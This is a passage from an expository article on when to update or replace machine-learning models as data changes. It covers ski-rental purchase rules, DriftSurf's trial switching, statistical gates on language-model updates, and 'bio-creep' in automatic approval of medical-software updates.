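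Choosing the purchase day at random gives a better trade-off on average. For k = 0.5 and a high purchase price, the limits on expected cost fall from 1.5 and 3 to about 1.27 and 2.54. Wei and Zhang prove that no rule can improve on this trade-off either.

Unlike Hedge, the ski-rental rule needs no record of past predictions. Its guarantee depends on the prices, so a price change can weaken it but a late outcome doesn't. If skis triple in price while a skier is still renting under the conventional rule, the skier pays $399 in total instead of $199, when buying on the first day would have cost $100.

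### Switching after the new model does better

Many adaptive methods discard the old model as soon as a detector raises an alarm, which is costly if the alarm is false. DriftSurf, from Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues (2020), in *DriftSurf*, uses an alarm only to begin a trial. It works in batches:

1. Normally, it keeps training one model for predictions and checks its error on each new batch.
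2. If the error exceeds the model's best past error by a set margin, it starts a new model and trains both.
3. During the trial, it makes each prediction with whichever model did better on the previous batch.
4. At the end, it keeps the model with the lower error over the whole trial.

A trial that began by mistake usually ends with the old model still in place. If the change is real, DriftSurf can start using the new model within one batch of when it becomes more accurate. A shock that lasts one batch can still cause some harm, because step 3 may select a new model trained only on the shock, which will predict the next batch poorly. The old model is still available for the batch after that.

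Tahmasbi and colleagues compare DriftSurf with an ideal learner that knows when each change happens. They prove that, after DriftSurf recovers from an abrupt change, its excess error will very probably be at most 3.5 to 7 times the limit they use for the ideal learner, depending on how quickly more data reduces the error. The proof covers only certain kinds of model and does not compare DriftSurf's loss with that of a frozen copy.

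Tests on 13 data streams compared DriftSurf with MDDM, which restarts after each alarm. DriftSurf made fewer errors on seven, about the same number on three and more on three. Its biggest advantage on real measurements was on forest records, where MDDM raised alarms continually and had an error rate of 31.3%, compared with 26.8% for DriftSurf and 26.7% for the ideal learner.

On the Electricity data set, the most accurate method ignored drift and kept training a single model on all past data. Tahmasbi and colleagues explain that the changes in the data did not justify starting again. DriftSurf reduces needless restarts but doesn't eliminate them. It also has to train two models at once and needs the correct labels for each batch before the next one arrives.

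### Accepting an update only if it improves accuracy

DriftSurf begins a trial when the current model gets worse. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) instead tests whether an update makes the model better. It studies language models that choose from a numbered list of options, such as possible subjects for a customer's message.

Each model went through four stages: banking questions, a control stage with no change, financial tweets, and requests that often matched none of the options. At each stage, it trained on 300 new labelled examples. A gate then compared the updated version with the current one on 80 other examples. It accepted the update only if the improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.10) and accuracy on examples from earlier stages fell by no more than 5 percentage points.

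The test uses only the examples that exactly one version gets right. Suppose there are 10 of these and the update is right on 8. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the update would occur about 5% of the time, so the update passes. If there are 20 and the update is right on 13, the probability is 13% and the update fails. Accuracy rises by 7.5 points in both cases.

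With the smaller of two models, the full method averaged 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for the best of five methods that accepted every update. But Saeed and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from how they trained the model. The table shows how much accuracy fell when they changed one part.

| Change to the method | Fall in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Train without stored examples from earlier stages | 4.8 |
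| Use a fixed penalty for moving away from the previous model | 3.3 |
| Choose stored examples at random | 2.4 |
| Accept every update | 1.2 |

The gate helped in only two of three runs, so even the 1.2 points are uncertain. It did reject the useless control-stage updates in all six runs across both models.

A gate that allowed an update only when it detected a shift or a fall in accuracy did much worse, lowering average accuracy by 4.6 points. It never let the model adapt to the last stage, where accuracy had not fallen but training could raise it substantially. In the health insurance replays, too, a drop in accuracy was a poor guide to whether a new model would help.

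The gate can reject a refinement that helps, as it did with the larger model. Training on the financial tweets improved that model's accuracy by 2.5 to 7.5 points on the 80 test examples, but the gate rejected the update in all three runs because there were too few examples to establish the gain. The other methods reached 69% to 73% on those tweets, compared with 66% for the gated model. The gated model's overall average was 0.4 to 1.4 points below theirs, although the differences were not statistically significant.

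The statistical test limits the chance of accepting any one useless update to 10%, but it can't show whether a real improvement will last. During a shock, an update that fits the shock may pass. The check on earlier examples provides some protection if the old conditions return, but each stage sets aside only 20 examples for it, so the estimate is rough. If each update is allowed to lose 5 points compared with the version before it, five updates could lose 25.

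### Updates that each pass a test

In drug trials, researchers call this kind of gradual deterioration *bio-creep*. A drug passes if it is not much worse than the existing treatment, and the next drug passes if it is not much worse than the first, so quality can decline at every step.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in medical software. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed each update to an approved algorithm separately. It had just proposed letting manufacturers specify in advance what changes they planned and how they would test them, then deploy updates without further review.

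The simulations tested several policies for approving updates automatically. An update passed if its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) were each no more than 5 points below the comparison version's, and at least one was higher. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, switching measures each time, so two consecutive updates together lowered both. In another, the proposals improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the sensitivity of the approved version at the end, in per cent.

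| Compare each update with | Proposals that slowly get worse | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (never update) | 78.8 | 69.7 |
| The last approved version | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| The original version | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| Every approved version | 77.8 | 79.9 |

Comparing each new version with the last approved one allowed bio-creep, a gradual decline over successive approvals. Comparing it with the original prevented most of this decline, but an early improvement could then be lost, because a version much worse than the improved one still passed against a weak original. Comparing it with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

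That last policy also limits how many mistakes accumulate through repeated testing, by testing each update strictly enough that the expected number of bad approvals stays below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. This strictness slows progress. When every proposal was a large improvement, the policy's average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3%, compared with 79.0% for approving everything and 68.2% for never updating.

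The guarantee assumes that patients and data stay the same. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by making the accuracy of each version rise and fall over time. The policy made few mistakes when the accuracy of all versions moved together, so that a worse update always looked worse. But when their accuracies moved in opposite directions, an update that was worse on average could look better for a while and pass.

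In that simulation, the guarded policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the frozen original. The final gap depends on where the cycle stopped, and the average gap over the whole run was smaller (68.7% against 71.2%), but the approved updates still made the system worse than the frozen original. The policy approved fewer than one update per run on average, so one or two mistaken approvals were enough to cause the loss.

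Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is fairly stable before using their policies. They also suggest that human experts could review the system every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### When the change also damages the baseline

A baseline can protect an operator only while the operator keeps it running. A frozen model also needs its original inputs, and the cancer registry in the earlier replays stopped collecting several fields that older models relied on. Even if the old model still runs, a lender that waits a year for outcomes would be choosing between its models using year-old evidence.

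The change may also make the baseline inaccurate. The original COVID-19 model predicted far too many deaths after the first wave, so a guarantee of doing almost as well as that model would have been worth little. Leaving cases to staff can also become a worse baseline in practice. Feng treats the loss from doing so as fixed, but in an epidemic the staff may be too busy to take over.

Keeping several baselines that are likely to fail in different ways gives better protection, and adding them weakens Hedge's guarantee only slightly. Adding a simple rule to a frozen model and its updated copy raises the limit on Hedge's excess loss over the best forecaster from 59 to 74 over 10,000 rounds. Ten forecasters would raise it to 107, or about 1.1% of the largest possible loss per round.
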